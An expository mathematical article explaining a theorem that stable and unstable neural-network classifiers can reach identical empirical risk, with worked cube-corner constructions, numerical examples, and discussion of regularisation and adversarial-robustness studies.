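# Can empirical risk minimisation distinguish stable from unstable neural networks that fit the data equally well?

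## What do stability and training loss measure?

A neural network classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns a label, such as the name of an animal. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Training searches for values that give few errors on a sample of labelled examples. In statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of such procedures, training is a case of empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

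A classifier with few errors can still be fragile. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a change too small for the eye to notice could make an accurate image classifier mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly. They found such a change for every sample they tried, in every network they studied, and named the altered pictures "adversarial examples".

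Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* that, for large families of data distributions, two networks of the same design can both have zero error while one of them is unstable on nearly half of the data. Both "zero error" and "unstable" need exact definitions.

### The classifier

The building block is the neuron. In the definition that Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, give, a neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number (a weight), adds up the products, adds one more number (the bias), and applies a fixed function $\sigma$, the activation function, to the total:

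$$\nu(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b).$$

A popular activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\sigma(t) = \max(0, t)$, which leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with zero. In a feed-forward network the neurons stand in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. With $W^l$ for the weights of layer $l$ and $b^l$ for its biases, a network of $L$ layers computes

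$$s(x) = W^L \sigma\big( \cdots \sigma(W^1 x + b^1) \cdots \big) + b^L.$$

When there are only two labels, 0 and 1, the last layer can produce a single real number, the score $s(x)$. A threshold then turns the score into a label, with $f(x) = 1$ if $s(x) \ge 0$ and $f(x) = 0$ otherwise. The decision boundary is where the label switches. Under this convention, which Bastounis and colleagues use, an input with a score of exactly zero gets the label 1, so a data point whose correct label is 1 can lie exactly on the boundary and still be classified correctly.

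A network's architecture is the number of layers, the number of neurons in each layer, and the activation function. Two networks with the same architecture differ only in their weights and biases.

### Loss and risk

A loss function $\ell$ puts a price on a single prediction. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, set out the standard framework around it. Examples $(x, y)$, each an input with its label, come independently from a probability distribution $P$. The population risk of a classifier $f$ is its expected loss over that distribution,

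$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big],$$

which for the 0–1 loss is the probability of an error on a fresh example. Nobody can compute this number in practice, because nobody knows $P$. What one can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss over the $n$ examples in hand:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing a classifier with the lowest empirical risk in a given class. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), for example, formally defines it as choosing a member of the set of minimisers. That set may have many members, and the definition gives no rule for choosing among them.

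Bastounis and colleagues use a slight variant. They sum the loss instead of averaging it, which leaves the minimisers unchanged, and they allow any loss that is zero exactly when the output equals the label. The sum covers both the training data and the validation data, so a network with zero loss in their sense has also passed the usual held-out test.

Practical training departs from this picture in two ways. The 0–1 loss is useless to an algorithm that works with derivatives, since it is flat almost everywhere, so engineers minimise a smooth surrogate loss on the score, such as cross-entropy. They also often add weight regularisation, a term that makes large parameters expensive. The general form, as in *Algorithmic stability and hypothesis complexity* (2017), is

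$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda N(f),$$

where $N$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty that Szegedy and colleagues used, weight decay, is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. A hard upper limit on the size of the parameters serves the same purpose.

### Stability to changes of the input

An adversarial perturbation of an input $x$ with true label $y$ is a small vector $\delta$ that makes the classifier wrong:

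$$\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x + \delta) \ne y.$$

Whether a network counts as stable depends on the choice of norm $\|\cdot\|$ and size $\varepsilon$. A network may be stable under one norm, such as Euclidean length, and unstable under another, such as the largest change to any single pixel.

The robustness radius removes the need to fix $\varepsilon$ in advance. It is the distance from $x$ to the nearest input with a different label, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes as

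$$r_f(x) = \inf\{\|\delta\| : f(x + \delta) \ne f(x)\}.$$

A network is stable, or robust, at a stated size if its radius at the data points is at least that size. It is unstable if smaller changes to the input flip its label at many of those points. The radius does not depend on whether the label is correct. A classifier that gives every input the same label has an infinite radius everywhere, and Bastounis and colleagues call such a model "perfectly robust yet useless".

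Robust risk puts accuracy and stability into one number. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from the population risk and let an adversary move each input before the loss applies:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(f(x + \delta), y)\Big].$$

With the 0–1 loss this is the probability of drawing an example that the classifier either gets wrong or would get wrong after some change of size at most $\varepsilon$. It can never be lower than the population risk, because $\delta = 0$ is among the adversary's options. The constant classifier now does badly: if half of the examples carry each label, its robust risk is one half. (Adversarial training, which fits a network to deliberately perturbed inputs, is an attempt to make this quantity small on a sample.)

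The formula for robust risk changes the input but keeps the label $y$ fixed, so using it means assuming that a change of size $\varepsilon$ does not alter the right answer. This is hard to dispute for invisible changes to photographs, but it is knowledge about the task that a list of labelled examples does not contain.

### Two thresholds on a line

Suppose the inputs are single numbers and the sample has four points: $-2$ and $-1$ with label 0, and $1$ and $2$ with label 1. Consider classifiers that output 1 when $x \ge t$ and 0 when $x < t$. A small ReLU network can implement such a classifier with the score $\max(0, x + 3) - (3 + t)$, and changing $t$ changes only one bias.

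Every threshold $t$ above $-1$ and up to $1$ gives zero empirical risk, including $t = 0$ and $t = 0.99$. The robustness radius at a point is the point's distance from the threshold.

| Data point | Label | Radius with $t = 0$ | Radius with $t = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-2$ | 0 | 2 | 2.99 |
| $-1$ | 0 | 1 | 1.99 |
| $1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| $2$ | 1 | 2 | 1.01 |

With the second threshold, moving the point at 1 left by just over 0.01 changes its label. If the adversary can move inputs by up to 0.5, the robust empirical risk is 0 with the first threshold and 1/4 with the second. At $t = 1$, the point at 1 lies on the boundary, so its label is still correct but its radius is zero.

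The empirical risk depends on $f$ only through the values $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)$, whereas the radius at $x_i$ depends on the values of $f$ around $x_i$. So two classifiers with the same outputs at the sampled points have the same empirical risk under any loss on those outputs, even if their radii are very different.

Whether two networks have the same training loss can depend on which output the loss uses. The two thresholds give the same labels but different scores. At the point 1 the scores are 1 and 0.01, so the cross-entropy would differ. Under a loss on scores, two networks are guaranteed to tie only if their scores agree at the data points. Such pairs are also possible, since functions that agree at finitely many points can differ between them.

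Whether more data would help depends on where the new points fall. If $P$ only ever produces the four inputs above, a million further examples will repeat them, and both classifiers have zero population risk as well as zero empirical risk. If instead the inputs with label 1 were spread evenly between 0.5 and 2, the threshold at 0.99 would misclassify about a third of them, and the probability that it misclassified at least one of ten new ones would be about 98%. More data cannot reveal the instability when the boundary passes close to the data through a region where no data ever appear.

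### Other meanings of "stability"

The word has several established uses in machine learning, and results about one of them are easy to misread as results about another.

**Algorithmic stability** concerns changes to the training data. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the definition of its uniform version: train an algorithm $A$ on two samples $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example, compare the losses of the two resulting models at any test example $z$, and take the worst case,

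$$\sup_{S, S'} \sup_{z} \big|\ell(A(S), z) - \ell(A(S'), z)\big|.$$

Theorists care about this stability measure because a small value guarantees a small expected gap between population risk and empirical risk. But a small value does not bound the robustness radius. For example, an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns $t = 0.99$ is perfectly stable in this sense, yet the radius at the point 1 is only 0.01.

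The example also works with an algorithm that learns. According to *On Learnability, Complexity and Stability* (2013), every ERM procedure in supervised learning has an asymptotic form of algorithmic stability if the class of classifiers is uniformly learnable (roughly, if enough data yield a classifier nearly as good as the best in the class, whatever the distribution). Thresholds on a line are such a class, so the result covers an ERM procedure that puts the threshold exactly on the leftmost point with label 1 whenever this separates the sample. Each time it does so, that data point has a radius of zero.

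The converse also fails. On the four points, the rule that places the threshold midway between the two classes returns 0. If the point at 1 is replaced with a second point at 2, the rule returns 0.5, so the predicted label at 0.3 changes and the uniform stability takes its worst possible value. Yet every data point in both samples has a radius of at least 1.

**Stability of the solution set** is a closely related property for problems in which ERM has many solutions. Bounja, Laayouni and Sakat (2026) study the whole set of minimisers in *A Mosco sufficient condition for intrinsic stability*. Their condition requires that, when a sequence of datasets approaches a limit and a sequence of minimisers for those datasets converges, the limiting classifier is a minimiser for the limiting dataset. They prove this for certain convex losses and leave the non-convex case, which generally includes neural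 networks, to later work. The two thresholds are also an example of ERM having more than one solution, but a set of solutions can change only slightly when the data change and still contain both good and bad classifiers. If the four points shift a little, the interval of perfect thresholds also shifts a little, and it still extends right up to the leftmost point with label 1.

**Stable training** means that the optimisation makes steady progress without oscillating or diverging. Zhao uses "instability" in this sense for generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other, and for deep Q-learning, in which a network regresses towards a target that depends on the network itself. Training can be stable in this sense and still end at $t = 0.99$.

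**Flatness** describes how little the loss rises when the weights and biases change, with the inputs held fixed. It differs from stability, although the two are easy to confuse in the simplest version of the example, where the score is $x - t$ and moving the threshold has the same effect as moving the data point. The difference appears when the score is $wx + b$, which allows its scale to change. The classifier with $w = 1$ and $b = 0$ has its threshold at 0, and the one with $w = 100$ and $b = -99$ has its threshold at 0.99. Each keeps zero error under any change smaller than 1 to its weight alone or to its bias alone, so the two are equally flat by this measure, but their smallest radii differ by a factor of a hundred.

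### Why the theory assumes so little about the data

A result is distribution-agnostic if it assumes at most that $P$ belongs to some very broad family. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf contrast this with traditional statistics, which usually starts from a specific family of distributions and estimates its parameters. Learning theory assumes that the examples are independent and that $P$ does not change over time, but it assumes nothing about the shape of $P$.

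We want a guarantee that holds for every distribution because $P$ is unknown at the time of learning, and such a guarantee covers whichever distribution produced the data. If $P$ were known, there would be little left to learn, since we could directly write down the classifier with the lowest population risk, which outputs 1 wherever label 1 is at least as probable as label 0. The drawback of this generality is that one awkward family of distributions is enough to defeat a proposed guarantee.

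Bastounis and colleagues keep the agnostic approach but restrict the family to fairly well-behaved data. Their inputs lie in a bounded cube, and any two examples with different labels are at least a fixed distance $\delta$ apart, which excludes the noisy labels and overlapping classes that the classical theory permits. This restriction strengthens a negative result, because messy data cannot explain the failure.

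Knowing $P$ exactly would not distinguish the thresholds at 0 and 0.99 in the four-point example either. The formula for the best classifier uses the probability of label 1 given the input, which is undefined at inputs that $P$ never produces. In this example $P$ produces no inputs between $-1$ and $1$, so both thresholds are optimal.

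## How can a stable and an unstable network have exactly the same loss?

On the line, the threshold at $t = 1$ made no errors, but the slightest change could flip one label because one data point lay exactly on the boundary. The theorem of Bastounis and colleagues uses the same idea in $n$ dimensions. Two small networks with the same architecture and weights but different biases can both have zero error, even though the boundary of one passes through every data point of one class and the boundary of the other stays away from all the data.

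### What the theorem assumes and what it proves

The theorem covers networks with $n \ge 2$ inputs, at least $2n$ neurons in the first hidden layer, at least one neuron in each later hidden layer, and a single output that passes through a threshold. The hidden neurons can use any continuous activation function that is constant below some point $\theta$ and strictly monotone from $\theta$ upwards. ReLU meets this condition with $\theta = 0$. Leaky ReLU does not, because it has a small positive slope where ReLU is flat, but the proof can use the difference between a leaky ReLU and a shifted copy of it instead. The theorem does not cover classical sigmoid functions, which are never flat.

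As before, the loss is non-negative and is zero exactly when the output equals the label. The output here is the predicted label after the threshold, not the score. Also as before, examples with different labels are at least $\delta$ apart.

A second number $\varepsilon$, anywhere between 0 and $\sqrt n - 1$, controls how much room there is between the classes, and the theorem needs $\delta \le \varepsilon/\sqrt n$. (In the formula for robust risk $\varepsilon$ was the size of the adversary's change. Here it describes the data, and $\zeta$ stands for the change to the input.)

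For each such $\varepsilon$, there is an uncountable family of distributions with the following two properties. Let $M$ be the total number of independent examples in the training and validation sets.

Part (i) of the theorem is about the unstable network. With probability 1 there is a network $f$ of the given architecture with zero loss on all $M$ examples. Yet for any $q$ between 0 and $1/2$, with probability at least $1 - e^{-2q^2M}$, at least $\lfloor (1/2 - q)M \rfloor$ of those examples are unstable in the following sense. For every $\alpha$ between 0 and $\varepsilon/2$, however small, there is a change $\zeta$ with

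$$\|\zeta\| \le \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n} \quad \text{and} \quad |f(x) - f(x + \zeta)| = 1.$$

Such changes are also easy to find, because a change drawn uniformly at random from the ball of radius $\alpha/\sqrt n$ flips the label of a given unstable point with probability at least $1 - 2^{-n}$, and flips $m$ of them at once with probability at least $1 - m/2^n$.

Part (ii) is about the stable network. For the same distribution and the same architecture there is a network $\tilde f$ which also has zero loss, and whose label stays constant within distance $\alpha/\sqrt n$ of every data point. The parameters of the two networks can be as close together or as far apart as one likes. In the 2021 theorem that Bastounis and colleagues build on, the stable network might need a different architecture, so the shared architecture is new here. (A third part of the theorem deals with examples that no one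 has sampled yet, and it matters for testing and certification.)

### Data on the corners of a cube

The proof is an explicit construction. Start with the unit sphere, which is the set of inputs of length 1, and place inside it a cube whose corners all touch the sphere. The corners are the $2^n$ points

$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}(\pm 1, \pm 1, \dots, \pm 1),$$

each of which has length 1 because its $n$ squared coordinates are all $1/n$. In two dimensions the picture is a square with its four corners on a circle.

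Every label-1 example is one of these corners. Each corner has probability $1/2^{n+1}$, so label 1 has probability $1/2$ in total. The label-0 examples also lie on the sphere, but outside a larger cube with half-side $(1+\varepsilon)/\sqrt n$, so each has at least one coordinate larger than this in absolute value. Such points exist because the condition $\varepsilon < \sqrt n - 1$ keeps the half-side below 1, so the points where the coordinate axes meet the sphere lie outside the larger cube.

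Every label-0 example is therefore more than $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$ from every corner, because it has a coordinate with absolute value greater than $(1+\varepsilon)/\sqrt n$, and each coordinate of a corner has absolute value $1/\sqrt n$.

The "uncountably large family" of distributions is less general than it sounds. The proof varies only the label-0 half of the distribution, which can sit anywhere in its region, and keeps the label-1 half fixed. The label-0 half could, for instance, sit entirely on one point, and each choice of point gives a different distribution. Parts (i) and (ii) also hold if the corners of the label-1 cube have unequal probabilities, and one can rotate the whole arrangement along with the first layer's weights. But in all these versions the label-1 data sit on the corners of a cube.

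### Two cubes, two networks

Write $f_t$ for the classifier that outputs 1 inside the cube of half-side $t/\sqrt n$, faces included, and 0 outside. Being inside this cube means satisfying $2n$ inequalities, two for each coordinate:

$$x_i \le \frac{t}{\sqrt n} \quad \text{and} \quad x_i \ge -\frac{t}{\sqrt n}.$$

One ReLU neuron can check one inequality. The neuron $\max(0,\, x_i - t/\sqrt n)$ outputs zero when $x_i \le t/\sqrt n$ and otherwise outputs the amount of the excess. This is why the theorem needs $2n$ neurons in the first hidden layer. The score is minus the total excess,

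$$s_t(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^n \max\Big(0,\, x_i - \frac{t}{\sqrt n}\Big) - \sum_{i=1}^n \max\Big(0,\, -x_i - \frac{t}{\sqrt n}\Big),$$

which is exactly zero in the cube and negative everywhere else. Since a score of zero gets label 1, the threshold turns $s_t$ into $f_t$. For other activation functions $g$ in the permitted class, $g(u + \theta) - g(\theta)$ takes the place of $\max(0, u)$. (A decreasing $g$ needs a change of sign.) If the architecture has more layers, one neuron in each can pass the total excess along, and any spare neurons get zero weights.

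The unstable network is $f_1$, whose cube has the label-1 data on its corners. The stable network is $f_{1+\varepsilon/2}$, whose cube is larger by a factor of $1 + \varepsilon/2$. Both cubes contain every label-1 example and no label-0 example, so both networks have zero loss, which is the lowest possible value.

The larger cube is stable because every example lies at least $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt n)$ from its boundary. A corner $v$ is that far from the nearest face, and a label-0 example is farther from the cube because one of its coordinates exceeds the half-side by more than $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt n)$. So no change shorter than this distance can flip any label. The bound applies to every point the distribution can produce, so part (ii) holds even for an infinite sample.

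### Why almost any change flips the smaller cube's label

Adding a small change $\zeta$ to the corner whose coordinates are all $+1/\sqrt n$ keeps the point inside the smaller cube only if no coordinate of $\zeta$ is positive. A random $\zeta$ from a ball around zero is equally likely to have any of the $2^n$ patterns of signs. Only one of them keeps the point inside, so the label flips with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$. This probability does not depend on the length of $\zeta$, except that a $\zeta$ longer than $2/\sqrt n$ can also push the point out through the opposite face, which makes a flip more likely. The robustness radius at every corner is therefore zero.

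The number of affected examples is the number with label 1, and each example has label 1 with probability $1/2$, independently of the others. Counting them is like counting heads in $M$ tosses of a fair coin. If $Z_k$ is the label of example $k$, then Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent bounded variables can fall from its mean, gives

$$P\Big(\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^M Z_k > q\Big) \le e^{-2q^2M}.$$

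The network is unstable on "nearly half of the data" because label 1 was given half of the probability. If the corners had carried 90% of it, the same network would be unstable on nearly 90% of the examples. The label-0 examples are safer under the unstable network than under the stable one, because they are more than $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$ from the smaller cube, which is twice their guaranteed distance from the larger cube.

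For the universal changes, which flip many labels at once, Bastounis and colleagues use the union bound: the probability that at least one of $m$ events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Each of the $m$ points keeps its label with probability at most $2^{-n}$, so the chance that any of them does is at most $m/2^n$. The geometry gives a slightly stronger result. A small $\zeta$ with no zero coordinate pushes a corner inwards only if every sign of $\zeta$ is opposite to the corresponding sign of the corner, which is true of exactly one corner. So almost every small change flips the labels of all the corners except one, and an adversary hardly needs to choose the direction.

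### The distance between the parameters

Multiplying each of the $2n$ inequalities by a positive constant $\kappa$ does not alter the cube, but it does alter the network. The first-layer weights become $\pm\kappa$, and the biases become $-\kappa t/\sqrt n$ (plus $\theta$, for activations where that is not zero). The unstable and the stable network then have identical weights, and each first-layer bias differs between them by

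$$\frac{\kappa(1 + \varepsilon/2)}{\sqrt n} - \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt n} = \frac{\kappa\varepsilon}{2\sqrt n}.$$

A small $\kappa$ makes this as small as one likes, and a large $\kappa$ makes it as large as one likes. (In the printed proof the side of the inner cube appears at this point as $2\sqrt n$. It should be $2/\sqrt n$.)

Stable and unstable solutions can be arbitrarily close, which Bastounis and colleagues find striking, but much of this closeness is an effect of scale. With ReLU, each first-layer bias of the stable network is $1 + \varepsilon/2$ times the corresponding bias of the unstable one, whatever $\kappa$ is. Shrinking $\kappa$ therefore brings the two networks closer by shrinking the biases of both. With $\kappa = 1$, the biases differ by the radius within which the stable network is guaranteed to be stable, so gaining a given amount of stability requires moving the biases by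 that amount. Small $\kappa$ matters more for whether a penalty on large weights could help, since it shows that both networks can have small first-layer weights.

### An example in ten dimensions

Take $n = 10$, $\varepsilon = 1$, $M = 1000$ and $q = 0.05$. This $\varepsilon$ is allowed because $\sqrt{10} - 1$ is about 2.16.

There are $2^{10} = 1024$ corners, each with coordinates $\pm 0.316$. The unstable network's cube has half-side 0.316, and the stable network's has half-side 0.474. Every label-0 example has some coordinate beyond $\pm 0.632$. Twenty hidden neurons are enough for either network. They can put the unstable network's boundary through all 1024 of these data points because each face of its cube contains 512 of them.

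By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the sample contains fewer than 450 unstable points is at most $e^{-2 \times 0.0025 \times 1000} = e^{-5} \approx 0.0067$, so it contains at least 450 with probability at least 0.993 (the exact binomial probability is about 0.9993). At each of these points, a change in 1023 out of every 1024 random directions flips the unstable network's label, even if the change is a billionth of a unit long. Under the stable network, no change shorter than 0.158 flips the label of any example.

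By the theorem, one random change flips all 450 points with probability at least $1 - 450/1024 \approx 0.56$. The true probability is a little higher because repeated corners count only once. A sample with 500 label-1 examples would contain about 396 distinct corners, so one random change would flip all 500 examples with probability of about 0.61, and if it failed, it would fail at only one corner.

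The two networks' first-layer biases differ by 0.158 when $\kappa = 1$, by 0.000158 when $\kappa = 0.001$, and by 158 when $\kappa = 1000$. In each case, the stable network's biases are 1.5 times the unstable network's.

### All the cubes in between

The proof needs only two cubes, but every cube with $t$ between 1 and $1 + \varepsilon$ separates the data with zero loss. Each of these cubes contains all the corners, because $t \ge 1$, and excludes all the label-0 examples, because each of those examples has a coordinate beyond $(1 + \varepsilon)/\sqrt n$.

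The robustness radius changes steadily along the way. A corner is exactly $(t-1)/\sqrt n$ from the boundary. A label-0 example is more than $(1+\varepsilon-t)/\sqrt n$ from it, and some points of the label-0 region come as close to that figure as one likes. So the radius that $f_t$ guarantees, wherever the label-0 data lie in their region, is

$$r(t) = \min\Big(\frac{t-1}{\sqrt n},\ \frac{1 + \varepsilon - t}{\sqrt n}\Big).$$

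For the example with $n = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 1$:

| $t$ | Half-side of the cube | Loss | Radius at label-1 points | Guaranteed radius at label-0 points | $r(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.316 | 0 | 0 | 0.316 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 0.319 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.313 | 0.003 |
| 1.25 | 0.395 | 0 | 0.079 | 0.237 | 0.079 |
| 1.5 | 0.474 | 0 | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| 1.75 | 0.553 | 0 | 0.237 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
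| 2 | 0.632 | 0 | 0.316 | 0 | 0 |

The guarantee is greatest at $t = 1 + \varepsilon/2$, the value that gives the stable network in the proof. The best cube can be different for other label-0 data. For example, if all the label-0 mass is at the point $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$, the best cube has $t \approx 2.08$ and a radius of about 0.342.

An entire interval of minimisers therefore has the same loss, with guaranteed radii ranging from zero to $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt n)$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be anything below $\sqrt n - 1$, the largest guaranteed radius can approach $1/2$ in high dimensions, which is not small for data of length 1.

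### Why more data cannot help

The stable and unstable networks also have the same population risk, as with the four points on the line, because every $f_t$ in the interval correctly labels every point that the distribution can produce. The unstable network is therefore not overfitting, which would mean fitting its sample but failing on new examples. Any other score that depends only on the predicted labels, such as the false alarm rate, would also be the same for both networks.

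Robust risk does separate $f_1$ from $f_{1.5}$. With the 0–1 loss and changes of any positive size, $f_1$ has a robust risk of $1/2$, because its prediction on every label-1 example can be flipped. In the example, $f_{1.5}$ has a robust risk of zero for changes up to 0.158.

With only the network $f_1$ and one label-1 example, the learner could measure the distance from the example to the network's boundary and find that it is zero. Minimising the empirical risk does not use that distance.

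### Does the result depend on data lying on the boundary?

This result may come from an artificial arrangement of the data. Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge the arrangement and trace the instability to an algorithm that has to produce a boundary and "is unaware that the data is placed directly on this boundary". We can test how much the result depends on this arrangement by perturbing the construction.

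As defined, $f_1$ depends on the rule that a score of zero gets label 1. If zero got label 0 instead, $f_1$ would output 0 everywhere. Adding a tiny positive number to its score would fix this, but the corners would then be a tiny distance inside the boundary instead of exactly on it. Their radius could be as small as one liked but not zero, which would weaken the example only slightly.

A harsher test is to blur the data by replacing each corner with a small ball of radius $\rho$ around it and drawing the label-1 examples uniformly from these balls. Only one part in $2^n$ of each ball lies inside its cube, the same fraction that made random changes so effective. In ten dimensions, $f_1$ would therefore misclassify 1023 out of every 1024 label-1 examples, however small the balls were, and a handful of examples would be enough to reveal this.

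But a stable and an unstable network can still have exactly the same risk. The smallest cube that contains all the balls has half-side $1/\sqrt n + \rho$ and zero population risk, and every label-1 example lies within $2\rho$ of its boundary. With $\rho = 0.001$ in the ten-dimensional example, this cube's stability radius is below 0.002 for half of the data, while the cube with $t = 1.5$ has the same risk and still guarantees a radius of about 0.157. Random changes of length 0.1 would still flip the smaller cube's output on label-1 points more than 99 times in 100. So for concentrated data, the smaller cube is unstable under very small changes rather than arbitrarily small ones, and not much else is different.

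As the balls grow, the two cubes differ less in how close their boundaries are to the examples. With $\rho = 0.1$, the average label-1 example is about 0.055 from the boundary of the smallest perfect cube and about 0.16 from the boundary of the cube midway between the classes. These distances differ by a factor of about three, compared with eighty or more before. A network's boundary could still cut through the balls and pass between the examples in a particular sample, but the network would then make errors with positive probability. Enough data would eventually include some of those errors, so more data does help when the data fill a solid region.

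The same can happen without isolated points, as long as the data are thin in some direction. Suppose the label-1 data fill part of a flat sheet and the label-0 data fill part of a parallel sheet one unit away. A network can put its boundary exactly on the label-1 sheet and still have zero population risk, because no example lies just off the sheet. Every label-1 point then has a radius of zero. The only difference is that a small random change is no longer nearly certain to flip the label. Half of these changes move a point to the wrong side of the sheet, so the probability is $1/2$. More generally, where $k$ perpendicular faces meet at a data point, a small random change flips the label with probability $1 - 2^{-k}$. The theorem's figure of $1 - 2^{-n}$ comes from putting the data where $n$ faces meet.

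Images are often assumed to be thin data because they seem to vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) studied the gap between the number of dimensions in the data and the number in the input space. They proved that, for two-layer ReLU networks, a larger gap does not affect accuracy on fresh samples but leaves an ordinarily trained network more vulnerable to changes that point away from the data. This fits the example with the sheets and, importantly, applies to networks produced by training.

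Stable and unstable networks can also tie on data that are neither thin nor placed near the boundary by design. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) consider inputs made of many noisy patches, with Gaussian noise on each. A few patches carry a strong signal of the class, and many carry a weak one. They compare two versions of the same two-layer network, one that detects only the strong signals and one that detects only the weak ones. When the dimension is high, the empirical cross-entropy of both versions becomes vanishingly small as the weights grow. Yet small changes to the input can fool the weak-signal version on almost every new example and the strong-signal version on almost none.

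The adversary's budget is about the size of a weak signal, so the adversary can erase the weak signals of the correct class and write in those of another class. The strong signals are far too large to erase. The two versions of the network tie only approximately in loss, because cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, and their weights are not close to each other. But the tie arises under a loss used in practice, on data that look somewhat more like photographs than the corners of a cube do. Stable and unstable solutions with equally good loss can therefore exist without the cube. Only the extreme features of that example depend on it: a radius of exactly zero, flips in almost every direction, and an exact tie.

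### Trained networks do not look like the smaller cube

Measurements on trained networks show the same distinction. For *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell pairs of classes apart in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3072 numbers each. Six of the eight people behind the theorem took part. For the median pair, an adversarial attack succeeded on about 90% of the test images. The researchers then tried 2000 random changes on each vulnerable image, up to twice as long as the smallest adversarial change they had found for it. For the median pair, only 0.17% of the vulnerable images flipped to the other class under any of the 2000 changes, rising to 2.57% when the changes were up to five times as long. With the theorem's unstable network, a single random change of any length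 would almost certainly have flipped a vulnerable image.

Sutton and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the data lie from the boundary. They prove that if a point is a small but positive distance from a flat boundary, the probability that a random change of comparable size moves it across the boundary shrinks exponentially with the dimension. They also build a model in which the typical distance goes to zero as the dimension grows. In that model, the probability stays above a fixed positive number.

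The family of cubes shows the same switch. Suppose there are 3072 dimensions and $t$ is barely above 1, so that each corner is a tiny distance $d$ from the 3072 nearest faces. An adversary can flip the label with a change only slightly longer than $d$. A random change up to $2d$ long is spread over all the coordinates, so a typical coordinate moves by less than $0.04d$, and the chance that any coordinate moves by more than $d$ is below one in $10^{100}$. Nearly every random change flips the label at $t = 1$, but at any $t$ above 1 almost none of those up to $2d$ long do. Trained networks resemble the cubes with $t$ just above 1 in this respect, but the proof does not use those cubes.

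Direct measurements of the boundary support this. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, examined ResNets, a common family of image classifiers, around 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images. They searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. The boundary was at a positive distance but stayed close in many directions. In an ordinarily trained network, they could go through about 50 perpendicular directions before the changes needed to reach the boundary became visible. A point just inside a cube's corner is an idealised case, since the boundary is equally close in $n$ perpendicular directions.

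### What "there exists" leaves open

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that learning algorithms driven by empirical risk "could be structurally incapable of distinguishing between stable and unstable solutions". This is true of the objective alone. If ERM means returning any minimiser of the loss on labels, then $f_1$ and $f_{1+\varepsilon/2}$ are both valid answers, however much data there is.

However, the network that training finds depends on the algorithm as well as the objective. Part (i) proves that an unstable minimiser exists by constructing one directly, without any training. Existence alone is also fairly easy to show, since in one dimension any sample that a threshold can separate has a perfect threshold at a data point. The theorem proves more than this, because its unstable network is small, fails on half of the data and matches the stable network on population risk too. But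 none of this shows how often training would arrive at such a network.

There is some reason to doubt that training would arrive at $f_1$ exactly. That network sits at the edge of the interval of minimisers. At $t = 0.99$ the cube contains no label-1 examples, and the error jumps from zero to one half. Moving one face of the $f_1$ cube slightly inwards would misclassify half of the corners, or a quarter of the data, so even small changes to the biases during training would probably disturb it. Networks with a small positive radius are less sensitive to such changes. If someone picked $t$ uniformly between 1 and 2 in the ten-dimensional example, the guaranteed radius would be below 0.01 about 6% of the time. However, training does not pick $t$ uniformly, and it does not usually minimise a loss on labels either.

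## Does weight regularisation or a different loss break the tie?

Practical training usually adds weight regularisation to the theorem's setting and replaces the loss on labels with a surrogate loss on the network's score. Weight regularisation alone does not separate the stable network from the unstable one. The surrogate loss rules out the proof's unstable network, but other networks that are almost as fragile can still reach a very low loss. Ruling those out also requires a limit on how steep the score can be.

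### Shrinking the weights leaves every label unchanged

Bastounis and colleagues argue against regularisation by rescaling their own example. They multiply the input of every hidden neuron in the unstable network by a small positive number $\beta$, in the same role as $\kappa$ earlier. With ReLU the score becomes $\beta s_1(x)$, which has the same sign as $s_1(x)$, so every input keeps its label. With other activation functions in the theorem's class, the score is not simply multiplied by $\beta$, but each neuron's contribution is still zero where its inequality holds and negative where it fails, so the labels stay the same.

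Shrinking $\beta$ also makes the score as flat as we like. Its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in the input, is $\beta\sqrt n$. The score is this steep just beyond a corner of the cube, where each of the $n$ coordinates contributes a slope of $\beta$. In the ten-dimensional example, $\beta = 0.001$ gives a constant of about 0.003, but the corners are still on the boundary, so their radius is still zero.

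The stable network has the same weights as the unstable one, so the two have the same Lipschitz constant for each $\beta$. Any cap on that constant therefore allows both networks or rules out both.

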